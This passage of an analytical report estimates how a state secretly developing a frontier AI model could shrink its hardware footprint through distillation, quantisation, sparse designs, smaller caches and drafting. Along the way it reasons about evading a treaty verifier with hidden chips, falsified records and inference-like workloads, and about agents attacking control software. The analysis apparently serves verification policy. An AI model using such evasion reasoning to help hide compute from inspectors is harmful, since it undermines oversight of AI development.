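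The Apertus results suggest that they can. The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 61.5% on benchmarks of basic ability after training on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 62.1% for a similar-sized Alibaba model trained on 36 trillion. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because Panferov and colleagues used only the most strictly filtered part of their data. After each developer tuned its model to follow instructions, Alibaba's also led more clearly on multilingual tests, 52% to 47%.

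Busbridge's team found that better teachers produced better students only up to a point, after which they produced worse ones. The probabilities of a much more capable model are apparently too hard for a small one to imitate. Bao's team found a similar limit for on-policy distillation in 25 pairings of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A student with 0.5 billion parameters scored 40.8% on a set of mathematics problems with a teacher six times its size, but only 37.7% with one 28 times its size. The team concludes that increasing the teacher's size helps only until it is about as large as the student.

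That would be a serious obstacle for a state that wants to compress 2 trillion parameters into 10 billion, but the evidence is mixed. *Ministral 3* confirms the limit for matching probabilities over general text, but Mistral's small models benefited from a stronger teacher in the later stages of training. R1's 32-billion-parameter student did far better than a model without a teacher, even though R1 has about twenty times as many parameters as the student. Bao's experiments used fairly easy mathematics and covered each pairing only once. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests a partial explanation: small students do better with short, simple reasoning than with the elaborate reasoning of frontier models. A covert developer could ask its model for simpler solutions, or distil first into a medium-sized model and use that to teach the student.

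### Why a covert developer is better placed than a copying company

Public discussion of distillation in 2026 was mostly about companies copying their competitors. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling the model behind ChatGPT (Wright, 2026, *What Is AI Model Distillation?*). In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude, and in June it accused Alibaba too.

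A company in that position uses the competitor's public service and sees little more than finished text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) develops a technique for this situation. The teacher models return only a written solution, without their weights, output probabilities or hidden reasoning, so the technique asks for a brief solution first and then for expansions of it. The provider can also see who is asking and close the account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that providers may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily, but that purchases of other users' conversations are harder to prevent.

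None of these restrictions applies to a state that distils its own model. It holds the weights, so it can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, run the teacher over the student's attempts, and prune the teacher to get a starting point for the student. It can use the full reasoning behind each answer, which made DeepSeek's 800,000 samples so valuable. It can generate as much text as its chips allow, and no outside company records the requests. The accusations against Chinese firms are therefore a poor guide to how well a covert developer could do. If copying through a public service is effective enough to alarm American companies, distillation with full access should be at least as effective.

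### What two routes would cost

Take a student with 10 billion active parameters and the earlier teacher with 100 billion. The most thorough route is to match the teacher's probabilities over a body of text as large as those that developers use for ordinary training. For each token, the teacher needs one pass, at about two operations per active parameter. The student needs the equivalent of three, because training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The cost formula that Busbridge's team uses then becomes

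operations = tokens × (2 × teacher's active parameters + 6 × student's active parameters).

For 10 trillion tokens, the teacher needs 2×10^24 operations and the student 6×10^23, or 2.6×10^24 in total. If an H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its nominal 16-bit speed, the work takes 75,000 chip-days, or roughly 840 H100s for 90 days. The teacher accounts for more than three-quarters of the operations. Running the teacher at 8 bits, and at the 50% utilisation that Erdil considers likely for processing input, would reduce the total to about 450 H100s over the same period.

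The route that takes less compute starts from an existing small model. Mistral, for example, has published its Ministral 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters under an open licence. Suppose the state fine-tunes such a model on 800,000 samples of 10,000 tokens each from its teacher, or 8 billion tokens in total. At 500 tokens per second per chip, generating the samples takes 185 chip-days. Training the student on them takes another 14, for a total of about 200 chip-days. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar figure of 5,000 GPU-hours, or 208 chip-days, for creating its fine-tuning data.

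Slower generation would increase the compute needed, but not enough to matter. At the 200 tokens per second that Erdil's figures imply for this teacher, the total is about 480 chip-days. A round of on-policy distillation using ten times as much compute as Alibaba's would add another 750 chip-days.

Pruning lies between the two. If the state pruned the teacher to make the student and then needed only 1 trillion tokens of training, the low end of Mistral's range, it would use 7,500 chip-days. This may be optimistic, because the state would have to shrink the model much more than Mistral did in any one step. In a smaller case, Nvidia cut an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 billion, using 194 billion training tokens in total. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that this took between 2.3 and 7.5 days on about 256 H100s, or 600 to 1,900 chip-days.

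| Route to a student with 10 billion active parameters | Chip-days | Time on 32 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities over 10 trillion tokens | 75,000 | 6.4 years |
| Pruning the teacher, then matching over 1 trillion tokens | 7,500 | 8 months |
| Fine-tuning a published model on 8 billion teacher-written tokens | 200 | 6 days |

The most thorough distillation is barely worthwhile for a small deployment. A state that wants 10,000 agents saves about 780 chips by running the student instead of the teacher, so it needs more than three months of use to recover the 75,000 chip-days used for distillation. While the distillation runs, it also occupies almost as many chips as the teacher would have needed to run the agents. With a million agents, the state would recover those chip-days in about a day. It would recover the compute used for fine-tuning within hours in either case.

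Only the 10-trillion-token route noticeably raises the chance of detection. It would draw about 1.4 MW for three months and may itself exceed a treaty's limit on training computation. How much this matters depends on how the state hid the first run. If it has 100,000 undeclared H100s, as in Scher and Thiergart's scenario, it can finish the distillation in 18 hours on chips that nobody has found. If it trained the teacher on declared chips and falsified the records, it has to account for another 75,000 chip-days on hardware that the verifier is watching. That requires a new set of false records, which inspectors can examine and more staff will know about.

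Fine-tuning gives a verifier much less to find. Over 90% of the work is the teacher generating text, which looks like any other inference. The smallest group of chips that can run the teacher can do the whole job in under a week, so a state that has hidden enough hardware to use its covert model can distil it on the same hardware.

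## What distilled models lose

A distilled model helps a state only with tasks the model can still do, however cheap it is to make. The most predictable loss is factual knowledge. Small models also tend to be less reliable on long and difficult tasks, though their reliability depends much more on how the developer trains them than their factual knowledge does.

### Room for facts

A model stores information in its parameters, and each parameter holds only a few bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training models on strings of random tokens. The strings contained no pattern to learn, so a model could predict one better than chance only if it had memorised it. The researchers converted the improvement in prediction into bits to calculate how much the model had stored. As they enlarged the training set, this amount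 rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a student with 10 billion parameters can hold about 4.5 GB of information, and a teacher with 2 trillion can hold 900 GB. This is a long extrapolation, since the models whose capacities Morris's team lists had fewer than 7 million parameters. Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for one model's adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. Whatever the exact figure, if it is the same for both models, the student has one two-hundredth of the teacher's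 capacity.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Reasoning alone cannot supply the answers, which include the year a museum was founded and the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li's fitted line implies a score of about 77% for a model with 2 trillion parameters and 40% for one with 10 billion. Smaller models mostly retain common facts. A tenfold cut in size lowers scores by about 7 points on the easiest questions and about 30 on those at the fourth level.

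Better training has done little to change this. Small models have become much better at reasoning, and Li calculates that if factual recall had kept pace, recall scores at a given size would have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method's size estimates can be off by a factor of three, and they are too low for models that often refuse to answer. Both errors are much smaller than the 200-fold difference in size between this teacher and this student.

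In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number of active parameters. A state could therefore give its student 200 billion parameters, keep only 10 billion active, and expect a score of about 61%. The weights would take up 200 GB, so the student would need at least three H100s instead of one. Storing more facts takes more memory but adds little computation per token, so it mainly raises the minimum hardware needed to run the model.

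The student can also look facts up. Li cites research in which retrieval succeeded on obscure facts that models could not recall. A large library fits on ordinary storage drives, which draw little power. But retrieved text takes up space in an agent's cache. At DeepSeek-V3's 60 KB per token, 10,000 tokens of documents add 0.6 GB per agent, so the single H100 has room for 33 agents instead of 46. Retrieval also helps less when the hard part is realising that an obscure result is relevant, because an agent has to know roughly what to search for.

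### Copying style and copying ability

Early attempts to distil ChatGPT transferred little besides its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned other models on ChatGPT's answers. Hired raters scored the imitations highly because their answers were fluent, confident and well structured, but on standard tests the imitations did no better than the same models before fine-tuning. Training on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers left accuracy on factual questions unchanged or made it worse, even as more training data brought the style closer to ChatGPT's.

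The finding about facts has held up. Storage limits help explain it, since fine-tuning on a teacher's answers does not give the student more capacity to store facts. The more general pessimism has not held up. R1's 32-billion-parameter student, which learned from its teacher's full reasoning, did well on AIME 2024. AIME is scored only on final answers, so a confident tone could not have helped.

Reasoning can be too elaborate for a very small student model to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained each model once on long solutions, with many second thoughts and corrections, and once on short ones. A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0% on five tests after training on the long solutions and 34.2% after the short ones. A student with 32 billion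 parameters did better with the long solutions, averaging 73.0% compared with 59.3%. In both model families they used, the long solutions began to produce better results somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Teacher size had a similar but weaker effect. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one lowered the smallest student's score by 3.5 points and raised a 7-billion-parameter student's score by 6.6. Some of the other differences are smaller than a point, and one of the five tests has only 30 problems, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

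An easy remedy is to mix long and short solutions in the training data. A student with 3 billion parameters averaged 45.9% when one in five of its training solutions was long, compared with 40.3% when all were long and 43.4% when all were short. A covert developer could do the same, although a student with 10 billion parameters is probably large enough to benefit from long solutions without the mixing. It is less certain that this holds for a teacher with 2 trillion parameters, because the largest teacher in these experiments was far smaller.

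### Cheap and expensive models in 2026

Muse Ember, which Meta released in November 2026, is the company's smallest model. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares it with another Meta model, Muse Wonder, on an index that combines nine tests of coding, office work, physics and other subjects (Artificial Analysis, *Meta*). Ember scored 36 at a cost of $0.14 per task, and Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that within a month Meta had replaced Ember with version 1.1, which scored 41 at $0.08 per task.

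The gap between Ember and Wonder varies widely by task. The first version of Ember matched Wonder on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. As a coding agent in Meta's own software, version 1.1 scored 46 points to Wonder's 44. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, the first version answered 21.1% of questions correctly and version 1.1 answered 25.0%. The first version's low score is partly due to caution, since it gave no answer to 64% of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Artificial Analysis rates as similarly intelligent overall, got 50.5% right, so two models with similar general scores can differ greatly in what they know.

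Amazon (2026) published a wider comparison when it released Ergo, a model it designed to be fast and cheap. For two of the tests below, Amazon used tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training. The other two tests are public.

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | 65.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
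| Terminal-Bench Science (public, research tasks) | 21.3% | 61.2% | 70.2% |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, very long tasks) | 20.5% | 60.1% | 72.6% |

Ergo, the cheap model, matches two of Anthropic's best models on DeepSWE, but on the very long tasks it succeeds about a third as often as they do. Amazon had good reason to present Ergo favorably, which makes the poor results easier to believe.

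Small differences in reliability at each step can produce this kind of gap. If a task has 100 steps and all of them must go right, a model that finishes 60.1% of such tasks gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and one that finishes 20.5% gets each step right 98.4% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same models would succeed 95% and 85% of the time, and a short test might barely separate them. This is a simplification, since real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows why short tests are a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Ember, which scored 69.5% on a test of using desktop applications when partial progress earned credit and 33.8% when only completed tasks counted.

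Distillation is only one possible cause of the gap these pairs show between cheap and expensive models. Ergo and Claude come from different companies, with different data and designs. The two Muse models are more closely related. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Meta said it trained Ember using another of its models, Muse Wonder Full. That may well mean distillation, but Meta could also have used Wonder Full to write practice problems or sort the training data. Prices are also a loose guide to hardware, because sellers choose their own margins.

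The Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE reports in *Amazon、オープンウェイトAIモデル「Ergo」を発表* (2026) that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would fill 1,100 GB of memory, which takes two servers with eight H100s each. A student model that fits on a single chip would probably do worse than Ergo on the long tasks.

### Narrow specialists

A state may not need a student that can do everything. A student with room for 4.5 GB of information can hold more about computer security if it stores little about other subjects. Specialists may also be easier to teach. Li and Yue's team found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student already specialised in mathematics learned much better from long solutions than a general model of the same size. They suspect that small models fail to learn from strong teachers partly because they lack background knowledge of the subject.

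The best test would compare one student with its teacher both inside and outside the student's speciality. Comparing the Muse models comes fairly close to this. Ember 1.1 has overtaken Wonder as a coding agent but still trails it by 3 points on the wider index, so it must be further behind on some of the other tests.

Specialists take little enough compute that a state could make several. Fine-tuning a published model into one requires 200 chip-days, so ten would take about two months on 32 H100s. Together their weights would fill 100 GB, a twentieth of what the teacher needs.

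Long tasks rarely stay within one speciality. An agent that looks for flaws in a power station's control software has to read code, but it may also have to understand turbines and an operator's manual in another language. A specialist model will tend to fail at steps outside its training, and one failed step can ruin the whole task. A state could instead have the teacher plan the work and pass routine steps to students. Meta quotes the founder of Cline, a maker of coding software, describing teams that cut costs by using Ember in this subordinate role. Delegating this way reduces the footprint per agent, but the state still has to run at least one copy of the teacher, so the minimum footprint stays at 32 H100s.

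### The cost of a success

A price per token says little about the value of a weaker model, because the model may need more tokens for each attempt and more attempts for each success. On average,

cost per success = cost per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

If one attempt by the teacher costs 1 unit and succeeds 60% of the time, each success costs 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 units. If a student costs a tenth as much per token, uses twice as many tokens per attempt and succeeds 15% of the time, each success costs 0.1 × 2 ÷ 0.15, or 1.33 units. The student is then only 20% cheaper per success, despite being 90% cheaper per token. If it succeeded less than 12% of the time, each success would cost more than the teacher's.

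The result changes completely with the difficulty of the task:

| Student's success rate (teacher's: 60%) | Student's tokens per attempt (teacher's: 1) | Student's cost per success, relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 11% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 30% |
| 15% | 2 | 80% |
| 5% | 2 | 240% |

Ergo would fall in the favourable part of this range. If each of its attempts cost a tenth as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5, each success would cost 13% as much on Amazon's coding tasks and 29% as much on the very long tasks.

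On a hard task, replacing the teacher with a distilled student can make the deployment larger. In the worked example, an H100 serves 46 student agents or ten teacher agents, so at equal speed the student uses 22% as much chip time per token, more than the tenth the formula implies. Each student attempt takes twice as long and succeeds a quarter as often, so the state needs eight student agents to replace one teacher agent. Replacing 10,000 teacher agents would take 80,000 student agents and about 1,740 H100s, compared with 1,000 for the teacher. To cut chip time per token to a tenth, the state would have to fit 100 student agents on each chip, which would leave 0.7 GB of cache for each agent.

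The formula also assumes that failed attempts are worth repeating. If the student has a 15% chance on every task, six attempts at each will solve 62% of them, about as many as the teacher solves in one. But a 15% success rate can also mean that the student always solves the same 15% of tasks and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts achieve nothing. Most real cases probably lie between the two.

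A state that gets six answers from its student gains very little unless a person or program can tell which one is right. Checking also takes resources, and the student needs more of it because it fails more often. In the example with a 15% success rate, the student's saving disappears if each check takes more than about 7% of the resources used for one teacher attempt.

### Which strategic tasks have a check

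Attacks on software have one of the best checks, because an agent that thinks it has found a way into a program can try the attack on a private copy and see whether it works. Code-breaking is similar, since the right key usually turns a scrambled message into readable text. A proof-checking program such as Lean can automatically accept or reject a formal mathematical proof. A state that wants faster software can time it. All of these checks can take little compute compared with an agent's attempt, so they suit a student model that makes many attempts.

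In ordinary programming, tests catch many errors, but a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain or unsafe to rely on. Amazon scored code quality separately, against a written list of criteria. Ergo scored 32.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.6.

In AI research, checking an idea often means training a model. If that experiment uses more computing than the reasoning behind it, as can easily happen, a student model with many bad ideas wastes far more computing than it saves. The state would do better to have its best model choose the experiments. The problem is worse for weapons, drugs and materials. Simulations can rule out some designs, but someone eventually has to build and test a real version, which takes time and staff and may itself be visible.

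Intelligence assessments, military plans and negotiating positions cannot be tested until events play out. The state could have the teacher review the student's work. By the earlier estimate for processing input, the teacher uses about a tenth as much compute to read a token as to write one. If the student succeeds 15% of the time and uses twice as many tokens as the teacher, each review takes 0.2 units of compute. An attempt and its review together take 0.4 units, so a success takes 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.7 units. A success takes only 1.8 units if the teacher both does the work and reviews it. These figures assume that the teacher's reviews are always right.

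Much government and military work is more routine, such as sorting documents, extracting names and dates, or summarising reports. A student that succeeds 55% of the time, using no more tokens than the teacher, would produce each reviewed success at about a fifth of the teacher's cost. The state could skip the review for some of this work, because a few errors among thousands of documents would do little harm.

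## Techniques that serve a model with less hardware

A state whose student model fails too often can keep the teacher and try to serve it on fewer chips. Some techniques for doing this lower the minimum footprint, others lower the footprint per agent, and a few lower one while raising the other.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each takes up fewer bits. A common method divides the weights into blocks of 128 and places evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in each block. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* levels, so the distance between them is

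step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^*b* − 1).

The operator stores the index of the nearest level for each weight, and the scale once per block. If a block runs from −0.15 to 0.15, 8 bits give 256 levels about 0.001 apart, and 4 bits give 16 levels 0.02 apart. A weight of 0.043 rounds to 0.043 at 8 bits and to 0.05 at 4 bits.

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they need. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2 — colibrì int4 container* lists a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters at 756 GB in 8 bits and about 370 GB in 4. The 2-trillion-parameter teacher would shrink from 2,000 GB to about 1,000 GB and fit on 16 H100s instead of 32, with 280 GB left for caches. The chips also read half as many bytes of weights in each pass, which makes every agent faster.

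*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters lose when quantised. With the best methods, 8-bit quantisation reduced accuracy very little, 4-bit weights reduced it by about 1 percentage point, and 3-bit weights typically reduced it by 3 or more. Losses were greatest on hard problems, and were up to four times as large on competition mathematics as on school arithmetic. Models distilled from R1 lost less accuracy than one trained by reinforcement learning, which helps a state that wants to quantise a distilled model.

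A quantised model may also need more tokens to reach an answer. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested two models on tasks that require several rounds of tool use:

| Model | Bits per weight | Tasks completed | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 16 | 55.9% | 5,351 |
| | 4 | 54.1% | 5,488 |
| | 3 | 47.3% | 6,611 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 16 | 52.1% | 6,556 |
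| | 4 | 50.9% | 7,425 |
| | 3 | 31.4% | 7,455 |

At 4 bits, the larger model loses little on either measure. The smaller one produces 13% more text, which can offset much of the speed gain. In another of the team's tests, the smaller model's 4-bit version took 292 seconds to finish a set of questions, while the 16-bit version took 285.

Reducing a model's weights to 4 bits can damage an agent without significantly changing its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and task on a simulated customer-service desk, and 4-bit weights did not significantly change the final score in any of them. In one combination, however, the number of calls to tools the agent did not have rose from 649 to 1,646. The score did not fall significantly because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation. When the team counted only conversations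 that succeeded with two failures or fewer, the 4-bit agent scored 17 points lower than the original. Another combination showed a much smaller increase in errors, and the other eight showed no significant change. A prompt telling the agent to diagnose each error removed the damage. Even so, an agent inside an adversary's network may not get ten tries, because a failed command can alert the defenders.

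Evidence on long tasks is more limited. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no statistically significant loss in 4-bit coding agents, but the problems were so hard that their best model solved only 14% at full precision and about 11% at 4 bits. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications. A state would probably lose some performance on long tasks at 4 bits, but much less than if it replaced the teacher with a small student.

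Accuracy losses grow quickly when models are quantised below 4 bits. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), one 3-bit method cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 85.6% to 47.0% and made the reasoning 4.5 times as long. Another method kept accuracy at 71.6%, and a model with 14 billion parameters lost only 4 points on average, so a very large teacher might lose even less. The nominal bit width can also understate the storage a model needs. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that a nominally 2-bit model solved 50.0% of 40 problems, compared with 67.5% at 16 bits, but its decoding tables brought storage to 7.23 bits per weight, which left almost no saving over 8 bits.

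One possible reason for the difficulty is that a fully trained model may hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, according to experiments by Morris's team. If so, storing each parameter in 3 bits has to discard some of what the model learned.

Developers can reduce the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. Lian's team used this method to raise a 3-bit model's accuracy from 65% to 68% and shorten its reasoning. At 16 bits, the accuracy was 73%. *QUASAR* (2026) reports an average loss of 1 point for an 8-billion-parameter model that uses 4 bits for both its weights and its arithmetic.

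Large models already use this technique. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training the experts, which make up most of the model, to work in 4 bits. Kimi K3's published weights take up about 4.5 bits per parameter. A state that builds its covert model the same way will have halved the memory the teacher needs before deployment, and can't expect to halve it again.

### Using a small part of the model for each token

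The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token. This mixture-of-experts design cuts the arithmetic by a factor of more than 30. All the parameters must still sit in the chips' fast memory, because the next token may require any of the experts and fetching them from elsewhere would take far too long. A sparse model therefore needs little hardware per agent when it runs many, but a lot of hardware to run even one, which is a disadvantage for a state that wants to run only a few agents in secret.

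Developers can still make the whole model smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main body and another 196 billion in lookup tables. DeepSeek reports that, before the final stages of training, it roughly matched the 1.6-trillion-parameter model in knowledge, reasoning and coding. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model would need about 374 GB, which fits in one server with eight H100s. It still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which is expected if factual recall depends mainly on total size.

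The model also uses only 8 billion parameters to process most input tokens, compared with 16 billion to generate each output token. Its first 20 layers process the input, and the operator can compute the cache for the last 20 directly from the result, so most input tokens skip the second half of the model. Agents benefit more than chatbots because they process far more tokens than they generate.

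### Smaller caches

In every layer, a conventional model caches a key and a value for each earlier token. The key is used to compute the token's relevance, and the value carries its content. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes memory capacity as usually the limiting factor when a model generates text. Shrinking the cache mainly reduces the memory each agent adds, since even one agent needs all the weights.

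Among the models considered here, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash goes furthest in shrinking the cache. It stores one compressed entry for several tokens, shares entries between layers and keeps them in 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, which is 437 times less than in the company's first model and about 67 times less than the 60 KB that Erdil gives for DeepSeek-V3. For an agent working with 250,000 tokens, this part would take 15 GB at Erdil's figure for V3 and 0.22 GB with V4.1-Flash.

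Linear attention removes the growth altogether. The layer keeps a table *S* of fixed size and updates it with each token's key *k* and value *v*:

*S*(new) = *S*(old) + *v* × *k*ᵀ.

The product of *v* and *k*ᵀ is a table the size of *S*, so the layer adds each token to the same numbers instead of storing it separately. After many thousands of tokens, the tokens' contributions overlap and exact details become harder to recover. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that simple linear attention retrieves information from long texts less well than conventional attention, and that many recent models therefore mix the two kinds of layer.

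Only the conventional layers in such a hybrid add to the cache, so the cache shrinks roughly in proportion to the ratio of linear to conventional layers, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) gives the example of Ring-2.5-1T, which has seven linear layers for each conventional one. This ratio shrinks its cache about eightfold, and compressing the remaining entries shrinks it by a further factor of 4.5, for a total reduction of about 36 times. Hybrids are also much faster on very long texts. With a million tokens of context, Moonshot's Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per token, compared with 11.48 for a conventional design, according to figures cited in *Exact Linear Attention* (2026).

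These designs don't guarantee that the cache will fit in memory. Kimi K3 is a hybrid, yet in SemiAnalysis's test a server with eight B300s ran short of cache space when serving more than eight long coding sessions. K3's weights filled most of the memory, and its conventional layers still stored cache entries for every token.

In sparse attention, the model uses only the most relevant earlier tokens when it generates a new one. This reduces memory reads and arithmetic but not the size of the cache. The operator still has to keep all of it, because a later token may depend on a different part.

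A state can quantise the cache of a finished model, and Liu's team found that quantising to 4 bits usually lowered accuracy by about a point. Switching to a much more compact kind of attention would require substantial retraining, so the state would have to choose that design before the secret training run or adopt it in the student.

### Drafting with a small model

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses ahead, and the operator keeps its guesses up to the first one that the large model rejects, then takes the large model's token in its place. With the standard way of checking, the output is as good as if the large model had written everything. If each guess passes with probability *a*, and the small model makes *k* guesses, then on average

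tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*).

In speculative decoding, if a small model guesses four tokens and the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each one, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. The minimum footprint rises slightly because the small model needs memory too.

The speedup from speculative decoding depends on the chip having spare computing capacity. A chip serving one agent spends most of its time reading weights, so checking five guessed tokens takes little longer than generating one. Large batches use that spare capacity to serve more agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that once none is left, every rejected guess takes capacity that could have produced a token for another agent.

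In most measurements, drafting helps less as the load grows. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that the speed-up for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch size grew from 1 to 128. In *AgentSpec* (2026), drafting made a coding agent run more than 2.5 times as fast at a batch size of 1 but slowed it down at batch sizes above 32. *JS²* (2026) found that drafting became counterproductive at high enough load in every configuration it tested, with weaker chips reaching that point at lower loads.

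The benefit of drafting does not always shrink as batches grow. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that the same Llama 3.1 model gained more from drafting at large batches than at small ones, though a model with about 400 billion parameters showed the usual decline. Long texts can also preserve the benefit, because reading each agent's cache keeps the chips waiting for memory even when the batch is large.

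The teacher is probably an exception too. In the worked example, 320 agents share 32 H100s, and each chip produces 500 tokens per second although its arithmetic could support about 7,000, so there is plenty of spare arithmetic for drafting. The chips already read nearly all the experts in each pass, so checking extra tokens adds little reading. With a single agent it would add more, because each guessed token may need different experts. A covert deployment of a large sparse model could therefore benefit from drafting at a batch size where many of these tests found little or no benefit.

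### Reading and writing on separate chips

Processing input keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating output mostly keeps its memory busy. If the same chips do both, a long new input delays the next token for every other agent in the batch. Large operators therefore assign the two jobs to separate groups of chips and send the finished caches from the input group to the output group. Each group can then use the batch size that suits its job.

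Together with batching and spreading experts over many chips, this accounts for much of the difference between good and poor serving software. Nvidia reports that the same GB300 systems produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens with DeepSeek-R1 in the MLPerf industry benchmark as they had six months earlier. Nvidia chose that comparison, but another company, Nebius, achieved the result under the benchmark's published rules.

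Separating reading from writing usually requires a full copy of the weights in each group of chips. For the 4-bit teacher, this means at least 32 H100s instead of 16, so a very small deployment would do better to use the same chips for both.

Separation could let a larger deployment use several buildings, but the volume of cache data that has to travel between them is an obstacle. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates that a conventional model, MiniMax-M2.5, produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second when it processes inputs of 32,000 tokens. A hybrid model, MiMo-V2-Flash, produces 4.7 gigabits per second, which is much easier to send to another data centre. A compact cache thus removes one reason to keep all the chips on a single site.

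### Newer and specialised chips

Electricity use depends on how many tokens the hardware produces per joule. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 produced about 1,070 output tokens per second per H800, or roughly 0.7 tokens per joule at 1.4 to 1.7 kW per chip. In the MLPerf results that Nvidia lists, 288 GB300s ran DeepSeek's R1 at 2.7 million tokens per second. That is 9,400 tokens per second per chip, or about 4.5 tokens per joule at 2.1 kW per chip.

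That is a sixfold gain over two chip generations, though a benchmark is easier than a live service. Other comparisons show larger gains. Artificial Analysis measured 24 times as many agents per megawatt on GB300s as on H200s. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim, based on SemiAnalysis's tests, of up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100's generation. The largest ratios tend to come from demanding settings where the older chips do especially badly, so they are a poor guide to what a state that is willing to wait would save.

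Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, processed 1.18 million tokens per second on 72 chips in the same benchmark. That is 1.75 times as many per chip as the GB300. The gain per joule is probably smaller, since each chip is likely to draw more power.

How an operator uses a chip also affects its efficiency. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found on H100s and H200s that larger batches can reduce the energy per token by spreading fixed energy consumption over more tokens. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) found the same on small desktop machines with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Splitting a model over two of these machines raised the energy per token by 18% or 19% at 64 simultaneous requests. Such figures usually count only the energy used by the chips, which *Where Do the Joules Go?*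 (2026) puts at 50% to 70% of a data centre's power.

Some specialised chips achieve very high speed by keeping the weights in memory on the processor itself. The American company Cerebras makes one the size of a whole silicon wafer. *Token Arena* (2026) lists its speed as 2,988 tokens per second for a single request to a model with about 120 billion parameters, and its rated power as 23 kW. The paper's energy model implies 0.15 tokens per joule for one request at a time and more than 5 when many requests share the wafer. Both figures are estimates based on an assumed level of use, not metered power.

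These chips are a bad choice for hiding a large model. A current Cerebras wafer has 44 GB of memory, so the 8-bit teacher would need 46 wafers and about 1.1 MW just to run, while the group of 32 H100s draws 53 kW. A state with a few urgent tasks could get much of the speed from software instead. SemiAnalysis describes TileRT, a program that served a 744-billion-parameter model at up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single server of B200s, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with ordinary software.

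### Running a model from ordinary memory or disk

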